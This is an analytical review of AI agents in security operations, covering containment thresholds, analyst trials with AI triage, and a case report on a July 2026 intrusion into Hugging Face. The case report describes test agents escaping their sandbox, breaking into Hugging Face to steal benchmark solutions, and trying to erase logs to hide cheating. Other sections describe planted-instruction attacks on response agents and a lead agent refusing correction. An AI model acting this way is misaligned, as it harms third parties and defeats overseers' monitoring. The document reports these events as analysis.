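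Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, added a way to detect mistakes during the response. Their agent, also a 14-billion-parameter model, predicts which alerts should follow each action and revises its hypothesis about the attack if the real alerts differ. On recorded incidents, recovery took up to 23% less time with this agent than with DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

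The 23% reduction is in units of time assigned to actions, not in minutes. Each action counted as one unit, a superfluous action as two, and a failed recovery as 20, so unplugging a server counted the same as rebuilding it. GPT-5.2 decided which actions were superfluous, but it was not an independent judge because it also helped the agent revise its theory. The agent needed about 20 minutes to write a five-action plan.

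*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, August 2026) measures time in real minutes. Its system, from City University of Hong Kong and Fordham University, rehearses commands on a digital twin, a working replica of the network. The replica had about 33 components, and the attacks had three levels of difficulty. The comparison models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

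| Attack | Recovered, new system | Recovered, best comparison model | Planning time, new system | Planning time, comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 72% | 80 min | 29–34 min |
| Experienced | 88% | 67% | 103 min | 71–83 min |
| Expert | 86% | 60% | 107 min | 77–90 min |

Carrying out the chosen commands took less than three minutes in every case, so nearly all the delay came from planning.

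The recovery rates are probably higher than they would be on a real network, because the same replica served both to check the commands and to test recovery, and a real network will differ from its replica. In the novice attack, the system identified only half of the attacker's actions, and 22% of the actions it inferred had not happened. Its 90% recovery rate in that attack is therefore surprising. A trial counted as a success if the plan completed all six stages and its commands passed the replica's checks, which may not reveal an intrusion the system had not detected. Every trial again involved an attack, so the results can't show how often the system would order containment when there was no attack.

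### A threshold for acting before approval

An agent that suspects an attack can act at once or wait for a person to approve. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, L the loss avoided by acting at once, and C the cost of acting wrongly. Acting gains L with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so its expected gain over waiting is:

pL − (1 − p)C

This is positive when:

p > C / (C + L)

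With invented figures, the threshold differs greatly between two machines:

| | Employee's laptop | Production database |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of isolating it wrongly (C) | $200 | $400,000 |
| Loss avoided by isolating it at once (L) | $5,000 | $600,000 |
| Act if the probability of attack exceeds | about 4% | 40% |
| Expected gain from acting at 20% | $840 | −$200,000 |

If there is a 20% chance of an attack, the agent should isolate the laptop immediately but ask before it touches the database.

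L covers only the damage done while the agent waits, so it depends on how quickly someone answers. If the $600,000 builds up evenly over an hour and the person on call replies within five minutes, acting at once saves only $50,000, and the threshold for the database rises from 40% to 89%. A company can therefore reduce its need for autonomous containment by answering requests faster.

The formula also applies to the scoring in OpenSec, a simulator that gives one point for a correct containment and subtracts half a point for a wrong one. If we ignore the small deduction for each step, an agent raises its expected score by acting whenever p exceeds 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. The penalties are capped for each type of action, and mistakes beyond the cap add no further penalty. In a preliminary experiment, Barnes trained a small Qwen model on these scores. The model took a containment action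 in 75% of trials and contained something harmless in 70%, so rewarding correct actions was not enough to teach it restraint.

### Where the threshold can mislead

The rule requires the true probability of an attack, which may differ from a model's stated confidence. If an agent reports 90% confidence but is right in only 35% of such cases, isolating the database loses $50,000 on average, even though 90% is far above the threshold. A team can check stated confidence by grouping past cases by confidence level and counting the real attacks in each group. The laptop's 4% threshold is harder to check because even 100 cases at exactly that level would contain only about four attacks.

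*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found the opposite error, with language models confidently dismissing real attacks as harmless. The study simulated an organisation of 200 people with systems modelled on Google's published designs, and let the models close alerts they considered harmless with at least 70% confidence. The models removed 90% of the false alarms but also 31% to 44% of the attacks presented to them. Raising the threshold to 90% and keeping the riskiest alerts open regardless of the model's verdict prevented only about a third of these missed attacks. In the remaining cases, a model was apparently at least 90% confident that a real attack was harmless.

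Even when the probabilities are accurate, the small costs of unnecessary isolations add up. In the example SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, the agent escalated 19 real alerts and about 200 harmless ones. If each alert concerns a different laptop, the rule would isolate all 219, because about 9% of the escalations are real. That would avoid $95,000 of damage but waste $40,000 on unnecessary isolations.

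That calculation assumes the cases are independent. If the 19 alerts came from only two intruders, and each intruder would have caused $5,000 of damage, the agent would prevent only $10,000 of damage and the policy would lose $30,000 a day. Each mistake also costs more when the help desk has 200 people waiting to get back online. If that cost exceeds $475 per mistake, the policy loses money even if every real alert comes from a different intruder.

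An attacker can also manipulate p. Barnes planted instructions in the emails and logs that agents read. Crude orders succeeded in at most 7% of trials, but text that fitted the case succeeded in 15% to 25%. A trial counted as a success if the agent used a name found only in the planted text, sometimes perhaps just in a search, so not every success was a wrongful containment. Still, an attacker may be able to take a company's database offline just by making it look infected, so that the company's own agent isolates it.

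A higher threshold offers little protection against a good forgery. It is safer to count only evidence from records the attacker can't write to, and to limit how many machines an agent may isolate in an hour. This limit is particularly useful for laptops, because their threshold is low enough that even weak false evidence could set off hundreds of isolations.

Some actions destroy evidence. In Hammar and colleagues' model answer for a ransomware infection, responders copy the server's entire disk before wiping it. An agent that wiped it first would remove the malware, but also the record of how it arrived. This harm occurs even if the agent is right about the attack, so a team should subtract it from L rather than add it to C. Disconnecting the server from the network stops the malware from spreading and leaves the disk intact.

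The rule also leaves out the option of searching first. Suppose p is 50% for the database, so isolating it now has an expected gain of $100,000. A one-minute search would show whether the attack is real, but a real attack would do another $10,000 of damage in that minute. Searching first, and isolating the database only if the attack is real, raises the expected gain to $295,000. Passing the threshold therefore justifies acting without approval only when no quick search could change the decision. The agents in OpenSec often skipped such checks even though they had steps left.

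### The dispute over speed and disruption

Supporters of immediate containment argue that an approval gate is useless if the attack is over before anyone reads the request. Hammar and colleagues note that a few minutes' delay can let ransomware encrypt systems or spread. In the PocketAgents trials where GPT-4o mini failed to stop the data theft, the attacker had the files by the end of a complete run, which averaged 224 seconds. Few people could wake up at three in the morning, understand a case and approve an action in that time.

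Supporters of isolation without approval can add that waiting also has a cost. For a laptop with a 50% chance of infection, the expected cost of isolating it wrongly is $100, while the expected cost of waiting is $2,500. A company that requires approval for every isolation accepts the larger expected loss to avoid the smaller one. If the agent was wrong, the employee can be back online within minutes, but the company can't undo the theft of files.

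This argument is strong for a single prepared action, such as blocking an address, but much weaker for a full recovery plan. The system with the digital twin took 80 to 107 minutes to plan, so a ten-minute approval would add only about a tenth to that time.

Opponents reply that an agent can read the logs correctly and still not know what its action will interrupt. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, describe an invented case in which an agent sees someone renaming files in bulk on a critical server and concludes that this is ransomware. The agent disconnects the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account its software uses. The renaming was part of an approved migration, and the agent's actions cut customers off from the service. The researchers, from South Korea's National Security Research Institute and Soongsil University, assume that the company had complete logs, a working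 human override and a rehearsed way to undo the action. None of these prevents the outage, because nobody told the agent about the migration.

Rare but very expensive mistakes strengthen this objection. If one laptop in 1,000 is running something that would cost $1 million to interrupt, the average cost of a wrong isolation rises from $200 to about $1,200, and the threshold for isolation rises from 4% to 19%. An agent that doesn't know which laptop is the exception can't raise the threshold for that laptop alone.

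*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, a 2026 paper, describes a subsystem that combines fixed rules with a local language model. The subsystem keeps an administrator in charge when a response may interrupt legitimate services or the evidence is too weak.

A second agent's objection may not be enough to correct a wrong containment decision. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes a simulated incident in which the lead agent contained the wrong one of two VPN gateways. The analyst agent named the right gateway and asked for a correction, but it lacked the authority to act on what it knew. The lead refused to change the target, and the analyst's own final record still listed the wrong machine as contained.

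A human approver may not know about the migration either, especially an outside analyst on a night shift. Kang and colleagues propose connecting the agent to the record of planned changes and, when that record is missing or out of date, letting it propose actions but not take them. This would have prevented the outage in their example, but it wouldn't help with unrecorded work, such as a sales team demonstrating a product from a test server.

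Whether an agent should act at once or wait for approval therefore depends more on the action and the machine than on the model. For an ordinary laptop, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, the case for acting at once is stronger, provided the company has listed the exceptions and limits the number of isolations. For shared systems such as the production database, the case for approval is stronger, unless nobody can answer in time and the evidence is strong. Kang and colleagues draw a similar line between actions that an agent can undo within a set time and high-impact ones, such as revoking credentials across an organisation. But a reversible action can still be expensive, since restoring a payment service after ten minutes doesn't bring back the customers who left. Software outside the model has to enforce whatever line the company draws.

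### What simulations cannot settle

A company cannot get its own values for C and L from a simulation. Two of the three planning studies assigned the same basic cost to nearly every action, and the third counted only recovery time. The dollar figures above are invented. A security team can estimate C from past outages, with help from the people who run each system. L is harder to estimate because it depends on what an intruder would have done in the minutes before approval.

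The published tests also provide little evidence of how a response agent would handle normal activity, which makes up most of the activity in a real SOC. The OpenSec and PocketAgents trials always included an attack. In a separate test of alert prediction, Gao, Hammar and Li found that their model had a lower F1 score on normal activity (0.57) than on the four most frequent attack patterns (0.74 to 0.88). An agent could therefore make far more wrong containments in a real SOC than in a simulation.

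These studies also don't show whether people would have made better decisions. Hammar and colleagues recommend human validation in most cases, but they didn't test whether it catches the model's errors. They call trials with working security operators a priority for future research.

A company can measure some of what simulated tests miss by running an agent in shadow mode, where it records the actions it would take but can't carry them out. After a month, the people who run the systems can mark which of the proposed isolations would have interrupted legitimate work. This gives a wrong-containment rate for real activity, including paydays and migrations. Shadow mode can't show how an intruder would have reacted, because the agent didn't isolate anything.

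## Experiments, field data and surveys on analysts who work with AI

In a 2025 trial by Microsoft, analysts using the company's AI agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. Most of the gain came from skipping emails that the agent had labeled harmless. When analysts read those emails and could see the label, they missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had mislabeled, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Studies of working teams suggest that AI saves some time, but none measured how many attacks the teams missed.

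### A randomised trial of phishing triage

Employees of large companies report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, and an analyst has to decide which ones are attacks. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested whether Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent helps with this work. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and doesn't name the language model behind it.

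He recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and gave each of them 25 emails to judge. For every email they received a folder with screenshots, the text, the links and any attachments, and marked the email as malicious or not malicious. They were paid between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups:

- The Control group (52 analysts) read the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
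- The Aware group (56) read the emails that the agent considered malicious before the others, and saw its verdict and a short explanation.
- The Blind group (59) read the emails in the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which experts judged malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so to give the analysts mistakes to catch, Bono relabelled ten malicious emails as harmless and five harmless ones as malicious, each with an explanation that fitted the email. Every analyst's 25 emails included one of each kind of mistake. Bono also told the Aware group that the agent was right about 80% of the time when it called an email malicious, and 95% when it called one harmless.

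### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

Microsoft's product closes the emails it considers harmless, so a customer's analysts never see them. In the trial, however, the Aware group judged all 25 emails. Bono calculated what would have happened under the product's normal setting by combining the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. The factor of 6.5 comes from this calculation and applies if the agent makes no mistakes and 12% of the reported emails are malicious, as in the set of 93. If 20% are malicious and the agent has a precision and recall of 80%, the factor falls to 3.1.

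A simplified version of Bono's formula shows why the filter matters so much:

attacks found per minute = m × r / t

Here m is the share of malicious emails among those the analyst reads, r the share of those malicious emails that the analyst recognises, and t the average number of minutes per email. A perfect filter raises m from 0.12 to 1. An analyst whose speed and accuracy stayed the same would therefore find about eight times as many attacks per minute, even without reading the agent's explanations, which can only change r and t.

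Bono applied the same calculation to the Blind group, which saw no explanations. He attributes 83% of the gain to the filter and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. The filter's share arises because the analyst stops after the flagged emails. The paper also describes this share as the effect of ordering the queue, but an analyst who reads all 25 emails would find the same attacks in the same time in any order.

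The "77% improvement in verdict accuracy" is a rise in F1 from 0.53 to 0.93, and it depends on the same assumptions. If the agent is perfect and nobody reads the emails it clears, the team can't raise a false alarm, so its precision is 100%. The agent alone would have scored 1.0, but the analysts lowered the score by rejecting 12% of its correct malicious verdicts. With an agent that has 80% precision and recall, the team scored 0.77, and the agent alone would have scored 0.80. The trial is good evidence that the agent outperformed the Control group, but it doesn't show that an analyst working with the agent does better than the agent alone.

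The Control group's precision was also only 42%, which made it easier to improve on. The scoring may partly explain this. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so it made sense to call an email malicious at any probability above 20%. They also could not telephone the recipient or search the company's logs. A real team would probably raise fewer false alarms without AI, and the agent would then improve the team's F1 by less.

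### When the agent is wrong

An analyst who approves an AI's verdict without checking it is said to rubber-stamp it. Bono tested for this by comparing how often the Aware group agreed with the agent and how often the Control group, which never saw the agent's verdict, happened to give the same answer:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group gave the same answer | Control group gave the same answer |
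|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

Bono concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. The Aware group accepted a false malicious verdict slightly more often than the Control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Aware group also spent 53% more time on each malicious email. However, each analyst saw only one harmless email with a false verdict, so the comparison rests on 108 answers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +25 percentage points, so substantial rubber-stamping remains possible.

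False "harmless" verdicts had a much clearer effect, nearly tripling the share of attacks that the analysts missed. Bono takes this as a reason not to have people review the emails that the agent clears, since they would mostly agree with it.

His own figures can be used to check that argument. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reported emails, 120 of them malicious, and its agent has a precision and recall of 80%. The agent then clears 880 emails, including 24 attacks. If analysts reviewed all 880 and performed as they did in the trial, the results would be roughly as follows:

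| Review of the cleared emails | Attacks caught, of 24 | False alarms | Analysts' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts see the agent's verdict | 13 | 120 | 26 |
| Analysts don't see it | 20 | 300 | 35 |

The hours are calculated on the assumption that the times in Bono's paper are in minutes. The paper labels them as seconds, but the time per email and the time for the whole queue match only if both are in minutes.

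Reviewing everything is expensive, so Bono's recommendation may be right for ordinary phishing reports. But "little benefit" understates the value of a review that catches more than half of the attacks the agent missed. The table also shows that seeing the agent's verdict leads analysts to raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. A company that reviews only a sample of the cleared emails would find more of the agent's mistakes if it hid the verdicts from the reviewers.

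These error rates come from mistakes that Bono constructed. The explanation for each wrongly cleared attack was generic text from a harmless email of the same type, such as a genuine Microsoft 365 message. An agent that actually misjudged an attack might write a more convincing explanation, or one with an obvious gap.

### How the display changes reliance on AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in aviation and monitoring work have followed wrong advice from automated systems and missed problems the systems failed to flag. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

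Explanations don't reliably reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises some studies in which they increased it and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone. In phishing triage, an analyst can easily check a statement such as "this link leads to a domain registered yesterday", but has to repeat the search to confirm a statement that no evidence of phishing was found. This may be one reason why the Aware group resisted false alarms better than false reassurance, although Bono did not test it.

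The studies summarised in *Trusting the Tool* suggest that analysts are less likely to over-rely on AI if they give their own verdict before seeing the AI's. This takes time, however, and *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that delaying the AI's recommendation can lead experienced analysts who distrust AI to ignore good advice. Its user study therefore used a display that listed evidence for and against each type of intrusion and gave no verdict. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few experiments have tested how such displays affect analysts' decisions to escalate.

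### Other experiments with analysts and administrators

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) tested Microsoft's AI assistant on 181 freelancers. Those with the assistant were 34.5% more accurate and 29.8% faster at IT administration tasks, such as explaining a failed login, that did not involve attacks. The control group could use other AI tools, and a quarter of it did, so the trial measured what Microsoft's product added to the tools people already had.

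Bono and Xu also cite an earlier Microsoft trial on security incidents, in which the assistant raised the quality of novices' work by 35% and that of professionals by 7%. Gains measured on beginners may therefore overstate the benefit to an experienced team.

Other experiments are small. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, lists a 2023 study in which analysts investigated 37% faster with a tool called HuntGPT, and notes the study's limited scale. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. Analysts who wrote with the model's help produced more readable summaries with less effort.

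### Response times in live operations

Experiments last an hour or two, but a SOC wants to know what happens over months. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), Bono, Grana and Xu, who all work for Microsoft, compared 89 organisations that had begun to use Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for security teams, with 88 that had not. They used data on 95,522 real incidents from March to August 2024. Three months after adoption, the time from opening an incident to resolving it was 30% shorter than expected from the comparison. They found no significant difference in the first two months.

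The simplest way to measure such an effect is to compare each adopter before and after. If its average fell from 60 minutes to 45, the saving would appear to be 25%. But attacks may have become harder or easier in the meantime, and other organisations show by how much. Bono and colleagues therefore calculated:

reduction = 1 − (adopters after / adopters before) / (others after / others before)

If the other organisations' average rose from 60 minutes to 64 while the adopters' fell from 60 to 45 (all invented figures), the reduction is 1 − 0.75 / 1.067, or about 30%.

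This method removes the effect of changes that both groups share, but not of changes that affect only the adopters. To make the groups similar, Bono and colleagues matched each adopter with an organisation that had about the same estimated probability of adopting, based on its country, industry and Microsoft licences. They concede that this doesn't rule out selection effects. An organisation whose security budget has just grown might buy the assistant and also hire two more analysts. Organisations that expect to gain most are also the most likely to buy, so even a real saving of 30% would overstate what others could expect.

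The analysis also counted only adopters that had used the assistant at least 200 times, so an organisation that bought it, disliked it and stopped would not have lowered the average. Organisations that adopted the assistant in July had no third month before the data ended, so the 30% comes from a different set of organisations than the weaker first-month result. The rise over time may mean that teams need to learn how to use the tool, as Bono and colleagues suggest, or that the early adopters were better at using it.

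The 95% confidence interval for the third month runs from almost no reduction to about 51%. Most alternative calculations gave similar estimates, between 28% and 34%. One that included very short incidents gave a lower estimate of 23%, which was not statistically significant.

The measure leaves out accuracy. If an analyst believes a fluent summary and closes a real attack after four minutes, the average improves. In the phishing trial, where accuracy was measured, the AI's verdicts did not make people significantly faster. The Aware group took about 51 minutes for the 25 emails and the Control group about 57. The assistant in live operations gathered information that analysts would otherwise have collected from several places, so it may well save time where a verdict alone doesn't.

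### What analysts ask a language model

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that runs security monitoring for customers. eSentire and the Australian research agency CSIRO funded the study. GPT-4 could not search any logs, so analysts had to paste in whatever they wanted explained.

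About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically "what does this do?", and 22% were requests for help with writing. Only 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and context and prefer to decide for themselves.

The 4% figure only partly supports this. When analysts asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested next steps, so they got opinions they hadn't asked for. The study didn't measure whether these opinions changed the analysts' decisions or whether the answers were correct.

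Use was also uneven. Of the 45 analysts, 34 used the tool little, while one sent about 600 queries. Thirteen stopped within two months. Most showed no sign of frustration, but one left after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request. All the analysts had volunteered, and those who kept using the tool found it helpful, or at least convenient, so an average over their queries poorly represents the colleagues who gave up. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data and interviews.

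### An agent's reports in a university SOC

By 2026, analysts could hand a whole investigation to an AI agent. Banstola and colleagues, from the University of South Florida and Cyber Florida, placed two doctoral students in a university's SOC for 14 months, where they worked as analysts and built an agent that searches the logs with read-only tools and drafts the closing report. The agent ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, on a computer inside the SOC. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real tickets between April and July 2026. US research agencies paid for the work.

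The analysts reused at least part of the draft in 91% of the tickets but agreed with the agent's verdict in only 67%. They deleted its recommended action in 34 cases, usually while keeping the evidence. Much of the disagreement was over how cautious to be. The agent labeled 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from the same alert, which students trigger when they connect their own computers to the internet through a common service. The analysts knew about this cause, which the agent could not have learned from any log.

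The analysts used the agent for only three tickets in the first four weeks, because they didn't trust its text and one of them repeated every search by hand. The researchers then had the agent attach a screenshot of each source it consulted. In the last four weeks, the analysts used it for 48% of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots probably helped, since analysts kept at least some of them in 90% of later reports. But the habits of two more analysts, new instructions for the agent and the passage of time could also explain part of the rise.

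Banstola and colleagues regard the disagreements as a reassuring sign that analysts didn't over-rely on the agent, and they report that one analyst caught a web address the agent had invented. But nearly all the analysts' corrections changed a malicious verdict to harmless (seven tickets), and the analysts agreed with all 38 of the agent's harmless verdicts. The agent may have been right every time, or analysts may have accepted a wrong verdict, as 46% of the Aware group did in Microsoft's trial. Nobody independently rechecked those 38 tickets, so it's unclear which happened.

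The time savings are also uncertain. The software recorded how long each ticket took with the agent, while for work without it the researchers had only the analysts' own estimates:

| Analyst | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of case |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

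Banstola and colleagues estimate a time saving of 30% to 50%. The recorded times include interruptions, so the true saving could be larger. But analysts chose which tickets to give the agent. If A3 mostly gave it easy ones, those tickets might have taken about 7.6 minutes without it. A5's figures could mean a small saving on complex tickets or a large loss on routine ones.

### Interviews and surveys

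Analysts' worries about over-reliance are clearer in interviews. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. False alarms are the traditional complaint in a SOC, but these practitioners' main fear has shifted to missed attacks as they delegate more work to AI.

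Thurner and colleagues showed the participants five risks and asked how serious and how likely each one was. The definition of over-reliance began with "Excessive dependence on LLM outputs may reduce necessary human oversight", which is hard to disagree with because the words "excessive" and "necessary" already imply a problem. The interviews still give useful reasons for the fear, but they can't show how common over-reliance is. They also can't measure adoption, because the study accepted only people who had already used a language model.

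*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what security practitioners write about AI tools on Reddit. People may be franker there than in an interview with a researcher. But researchers can't easily check which posters work in a SOC, and people with strong opinions post more.

The results of larger surveys depend just as much on how the question is worded. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts. Not keeping pace could mean that minor alerts wait until the next morning or that nobody ever reads serious ones. A team could also reduce this workload by deleting bad detection rules, as well as by buying an AI agent.

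The phrase "uses AI" is even vaguer, because it covers both an analyst who asks ChatGPT to correct an email and a company whose agent closes half of its alerts. Survey designers who want to measure autonomy should ask which actions the AI may take without approval, and on what share of alerts it does so. To measure trust, they could ask analysts how many of the AI's last 20 verdicts they checked against the logs. The answers would still rely on memory, but they would describe what analysts did rather than how they feel about AI in general.

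### Loss of skill

None of the trials or field studies measured whether analysts get worse at investigating after long use of AI. The university SOC, which trains students for security careers, gives some reason for concern. Near the end of the study, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The same person also said that the tool took over boring procedural work and left more time for analysis, but an analyst who learns more from each case could still forget how to search the logs.

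Research on office work suggests that people are poor judges of how AI affects their skills. *Trusting the Tool* describes a recent finding that fluent AI help gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least learning. If the same is true in a SOC, asking analysts whether their skills have suffered won't reveal much.

A direct test of how early AI use affects analysts' ability to work without it would take a year but little technology. A company could randomly assign half of its new analysts to use AI from the first day and the other half to start after six months. At six months and again at one year, everyone would investigate the same staged attacks without AI. Smaller teams could at least compare normal days with days when the tool is down for maintenance, measuring how long tickets take and how many an experienced colleague has to correct.

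The question matters most for junior analysts, who gained the most from the assistant in Microsoft's earlier trial and have the most to learn. The university SOC gave its agent only to people with at least six months' experience, so that they would notice its mistakes. If every SOC eliminated entry-level work, SOCs would eventually run out of people with that experience.

### How to test a vendor's figure

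In Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI*, an author who promotes the security vendor Exaforce writes that a customer, Invisible Technologies, cut its average investigation time by 95% and saved the time of more than six full-time employees each month. The article doesn't give the earlier average or the number of alerts, or explain how the time was measured.

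The two figures are hard to reconcile with the description of a "lean" team. If six employees' time is 95% of what investigations used to take, investigations alone must have taken more than six people's time. The saving may instead include the agent's investigations of alerts that nobody would otherwise have opened. Those investigations could be valuable, but they don't free anyone for other work.

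A change in the mix of cases can also cause a large fall in the average. Suppose a team handles 50 easy alerts that take five minutes each and 50 hard ones that take an hour each, for an average of 32.5 minutes. If a noisy new detection rule then adds 400 easy alerts, the average drops by 68% to 10.5 minutes, although no investigation has become faster and the team has 33 more hours of work.

To test the claim, the company would need a record of every alert showing its type, when it arrived, when it received a final verdict, who or what closed it, and whether anyone reopened it later. It could then compare alerts of the same type. A better test would run for two months and randomly assign half of the alerts of each type to the agent and the rest to analysts working without it. Random assignment would prevent the selection of easy cases and changes in the mix of cases from biasing the comparison.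 Analysts may still work faster on their half because they have fewer alerts to handle.

Speed is easy to measure, but to measure accuracy, the company would have to plant harmless simulated attacks in both halves. About 36 attacks in each half would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Microsoft's trial, where the share of missed attacks rose from 17% to 46%. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, it would need nearly 700 in each.

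Sophos, a security company whose monitoring service has more than 60,000 customers, says its automated systems close over half of the cases. PCQuest reported the figure in an interview with Aaron Bugal, one of the company's security executives. The figure measures how much work the systems do, but not how many of the closed cases were attacks. Bugal advises customers to review such decisions during the first 90 to 180 days, and a vendor that does the same could publish the share it got wrong.

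## A case report: AI in the response to the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, used language models both to detect an intrusion in July 2026 and to work out what the intruder had done. The models helped more with the investigation than with detection. They analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, but the early warnings were never given a high enough severity, and the intruder was in the company's systems for about two and a half days.

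The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Without a person directing the individual steps, the agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the solutions to the test.

### Weak signals over a weekend

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the attack ended, credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security telemetry. The system linked several signals, which alerted the company to the compromise.

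Linking works because weak evidence adds up. In an invented example, the odds that a certain machine is compromised are 1 to 10,000, and each of several odd events is three times as likely on a compromised machine as on a healthy one. After n independent events:

new odds = old odds × 3ⁿ

One event raises the probability of a compromise from 0.01% to 0.03%, which is too low to justify paging anyone. Ten events raise it to about 86%, but if a single faulty script caused all ten, they provide little more evidence than one. A language model can read the records and judge whether the events share a harmless cause, while a fixed rule can only check for causes its author foresaw. The disclosure gives no figures on how often Hugging Face's system judges this correctly.

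Hugging Face's longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on July 27. According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, it is less favorable about the detection. Several security tools, including the SIEM, produced signals, but nobody raised the severity of the alerts as they should have, and the signals weren't connected while the attack was running. This is hard to reconcile with the disclosure, unless the system linked the signals late or linked them without raising the severity of the combined case enough to page someone.

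The agents broke in on Saturday, July 11, and took 7,677 recorded actions that day, or about five a minute. OpenAI calculates in its technical report on the incident that they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. noze reports that at 22:43 UTC on Saturday they stole the credential that opened several of these groups. Their last recorded action came nearly 40 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access.

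The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert or of the first human response, so outsiders can't tell how much of this delay came from the software and how much from the people. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the delay was partly due to weekend cover, which a more accurate triage model would not have fixed.

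### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

Responders usually know an intruder only from traces in their own logs, but while stopping this intrusion, Hugging Face's team also retrieved part of the attacking agents' logs. The logs came from the server where the agents ran the attack, which they had taken over from a customer of the cloud company Modal who was using it to test code. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's description of how it matched these logs with its own platform's records.

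The recovered logs contain 17,613 actions from July 9 to 13, which the team sorted into about 6,280 groups. The logs are incomplete, and the disclosure gives a total of "tens of thousands" of automated actions. The logs also include many actions that took place outside Hugging Face's systems. About 28% date from July 9 and 10, before the agents first read files on the company's servers, so one of the main tasks was to find out which actions had affected the company.

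Hugging Face ran its own AI agents over the full log. The agents put the events in order, listed the attacker's addresses and other indicators, identified the stolen credentials, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company claims this took hours instead of the usual days.

The claim is plausible. At one minute per action, one analyst would need 294 hours, or about 37 working days. At one minute per group of actions, five analysts would need two to three days. However, the team published its full timeline 11 days after the disclosure, so the "hours" presumably refer to a first working version. That version left out who was behind the attack, and on July 16 Hugging Face still didn't know which model the agents were using.

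The clearest benefit came from decoding. The intruder had split up and scrambled much of its data, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. With a language model's help, the team worked out the scheme and found the rest. Replacing only the credentials found by the plain search would have left three in four working. Decoding is a good job for an AI model because a wrong key produces gibberish, so people can easily check the result.

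A model's account of what happened is harder to check, particularly when it relies on the intruder's own records. An agent may record that it has gained administrator access when it hasn't, or it may tamper with the record. OpenAI found that the models in this incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on. But the agents had full control of the Modal customer's server, so Hugging Face had good reason to compare the logs from that server with records the agents were less able to change.

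Some of the most reassuring checks needed no AI. Noze reports that the company compared its published software packages with their expected digital fingerprints and found no changes, and that network traffic records ruled out bulk copying of an internal database.

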